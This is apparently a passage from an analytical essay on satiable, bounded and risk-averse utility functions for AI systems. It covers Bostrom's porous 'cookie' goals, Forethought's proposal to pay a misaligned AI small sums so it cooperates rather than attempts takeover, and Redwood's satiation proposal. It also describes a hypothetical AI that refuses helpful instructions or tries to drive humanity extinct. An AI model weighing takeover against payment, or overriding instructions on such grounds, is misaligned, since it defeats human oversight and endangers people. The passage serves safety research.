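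The remaining fix is to make utility linear in lives and subtract the real costs of producing them. As with Ada's grants, returns then diminish only because costs rise. Mistakes about costs can still lead to bad choices, but the system can discover them by looking at its own projects, which it can't do with mistakes about unreachable galaxies. However, the function doesn't rule out long shots, so the system is reckless in the sense that Beckstead and Thomas use. With a linear objective, the system also never has enough, which affects how it deals with everyone else.

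### Trade between satiable and linear goals

A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources can bring it close to its maximum. Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of winning control of 10^11 galaxies. If both have linear goals, no division of the galaxies can give both of them more than they expect to get. Avoiding a fight can benefit both, but otherwise one side's gain is the other's loss.

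Suppose one of them has utility 1 − e^(−x/K), where x is the number of galaxies it controls and K is ten million. A guaranteed 100 million galaxies would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.99995. The linear system could give up this thousandth of the total and almost double the number of galaxies it expects to control, so both would be much better off.

This deal depends on the system's satiable goal covering only the galaxies it controls. If the system valued the logarithm of the number of galaxies devoted to its goal anywhere, and there were already 10^20 such galaxies, its utility would be almost linear over the galaxies in dispute. It would demand nearly half of the disputed galaxies, as a linear system would.

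Two people with linear goals can still gain from trade if the same resources can serve both goals. In its essay on moral public goods, Forethought imagines two people who each own a galaxy, one of whom values pleasure and the other freedom. If they both built societies nearly ideal by both standards, each would get almost two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. Even a perfect compromise would only double the value for each, and a hundredfold gain would require a society nearly ideal by a hundred standards. Forethought doubts that one usually exists.

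Goods that everyone values a little can produce much larger gains. In one of Forethought's examples, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g

where x is the person's spending on basic needs, y is their spending on self-sims and g is everyone's total spending on consensium, the private and shared goods from the earlier example.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-sims | Consensium |
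|---|---|---|---|
| One person who controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Basic needs are satiable, so one of the linear goods gets nearly all the money in every row. If everyone agrees to contribute equally, each person's dollar brings ten billion dollars of consensium, which is worth twice as much to them as a dollar of self-sims.

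The agreement is hard to sustain because each person would prefer that the others pay. Forethought found that voluntary contracts usually fail in its models unless the gains are extremely large, and it currently favours governments that can tax people to fund shared goods.

The result also depends on the preferences being linear. If returns diminish, coordination still helps or does no harm in the cases that Forethought checked. But dividing resources among many people who can't coordinate may reduce spending on shared goods, because each person satisfies their own most pressing wants first. Coordination makes no difference for people who devote a fixed fraction of their budget to shared goods whatever the price.

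### A goal that only others can satisfy

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) proposes a goal that takes few resources to satisfy in any one place but covers an enormous domain. It is a fallback for developers who don't know how to give a superintelligent AI human values. They would instead give the AI the goal of having other AIs across the universe produce a "cookie", an easily made object such as a particular data file. Distant AIs could predict this and make cookies in return for influence over what our AI does. If some of those AIs had goals that included human interests, they might use that influence to help us.

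Developers could add this "porous" goal to another one. If U₁ is the value of the main goal and is positive, the combined utility is roughly

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₂ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far others have satisfied the porous goal. Suppose U₁ is the number of galaxies that the AI fills with paperclips, it controls 10^11 of them, and γ is 0.1. If U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, persuading another 1% of them is worth up to about 10^8 galaxies. (Bostrom gives a figure of 10^9, which is ten times what the formula implies.)

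The unknown size of the world is a problem here too. Bostrom first considers letting U₂ be the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, where a Hubble volume is roughly the region of space that an observer can see. If only one in 10^200 of these regions contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can raise U by at most one part in 10^201, so our AI would ignore them.

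Using the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie solves this problem, but it rewards an alien AI for copying itself to increase its weight. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, though an AI could then gain by preventing others from arising.

There could also be so many alien AIs that each one's share of influence is worth no more than a cookie. To prevent this, Bostrom would limit the goal to a catchment area, which could consist of a fixed number of the closest AIs. A fixed volume would be a poor choice because estimates of how common alien AIs are range over many orders of magnitude. With a fixed number, the area would be larger if alien AIs were rarer, so nobody would need to know how common they are.

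A porous goal does not limit a system's preferences. The system can make its own cookie using almost no resources, but it still prefers that others make theirs, so it has a reason to trade.

Bostrom also sees a more general use for mixed objectives when human values are satiable. If a thousand galaxies are enough to satisfy those values, an AI could devote 99% of 10^11 galaxies to something else with almost no loss by human standards. It may then be more important to give human values some weight than to exclude everything else. The argument is weaker for linear values, because the same split would lose 99% of the achievable value.

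### A ceiling without a floor

An objective could instead cap the total value of everything. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought asks whether such a cap could justify concentrating only on preventing catastrophes that would end or permanently ruin humanity's future. If almost every future without such a catastrophe came close to the cap, improving those futures further would add little value.

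The ceiling would have to lie within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that the world is not already close to it. We can't check the second condition without knowing how much good exists elsewhere. Forethought notes that if a lot of good does exist elsewhere, the curve is close to a straight line for anything we can affect.

Bad futures are a more serious problem. Forethought finds it very implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Suppose value has no floor but does have a ceiling, which a happy civilisation of a hundred billion people in our solar system would nearly reach. Someone could use all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach to create suffering. If the chance of this is more than one in 10^22, humanity's survival is bad in expectation,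 and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

The exponential function makes this worse, as Russell's version did. In the worked example, 10^14 more bad lives than good ones would have a utility of about −3 × 10^43. Forethought says that an AI system with human welfare as its final good and an exponential utility function might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this function with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

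### Limiting what a system wants for itself

Recent proposals for cautious or easily satisfied AI systems mostly concern things that developers can provide locally. *Risk-Averse AIs* defines utility over the system's own wealth, including the present value of its future payments. Suppose an AI with unintended goals thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. If its utility is linear in resources, people would have to promise it nearly all of the universe. If its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, Forethought calculates that about $394 is enough, or roughly ten cents a day.

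Developers have much more room for error with this scale than with K in the worked example. The curve described earlier, which is 10,000 times weaker, would still allow a deal, though at 10,000 times the price. A curve ten times stronger would be a problem, because the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Developers can test whether the curve is too weak or too strong by offering the AI choices, without knowing anything about distant galaxies.

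Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes more broadly that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when these take little to satisfy. They would do so as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, and as long as this doesn't make it less useful or risk giving it more ambitious unintended goals. In the essay's central case, an AI mostly wants to help, but its drive to score well makes its safety research sloppy. Satisfying that drive might let it concentrate on work that is hard to check. Developers control the scores, so the size of the world makes no difference here either.

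Neither proposal works against every system. Forethought's payments fail if an AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. If an AI cares about resources that go to its copies as much as its own, one payment could satisfy them all. Otherwise, each copy needs its own payment. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since the sums are small.

A system that is cautious with its own wealth could still be useful for riskier work. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader, who may be cautious with personal savings but takes more risk with the fund's money because of how the fund pays bonuses. Paying the system this way requires someone to judge its work, which is difficult for tasks such as safety research. One solution is to pay later, when people can evaluate the results. If payment comes after five years, the $394 rises to about $633.

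A system that is paid locally still cares about the rest of the world if it wants the money for some wider purpose. An AI that spends its wages on paperclips may care how many paperclips exist everywhere, and that number could vary enormously for reasons it can't control. Taking over might reduce this uncertainty, which would appeal to a cautious system. But in Forethought's example, the payment needed to prevent a takeover rises only from 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18, no matter how large the uncertainty is.

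Training may also fail to limit a system's caution to its own resources. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* trained four language models on descriptions of a character who is cautious about "the resources under my control". The Gemma models learned this caution about money and applied it strongly to computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. The benchmark counted this as successful generalisation, but a developer who wants a system to be cautious only with its own resources would not want that caution to extend to other people's lives. All four models also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which nobody had tried to teach them.
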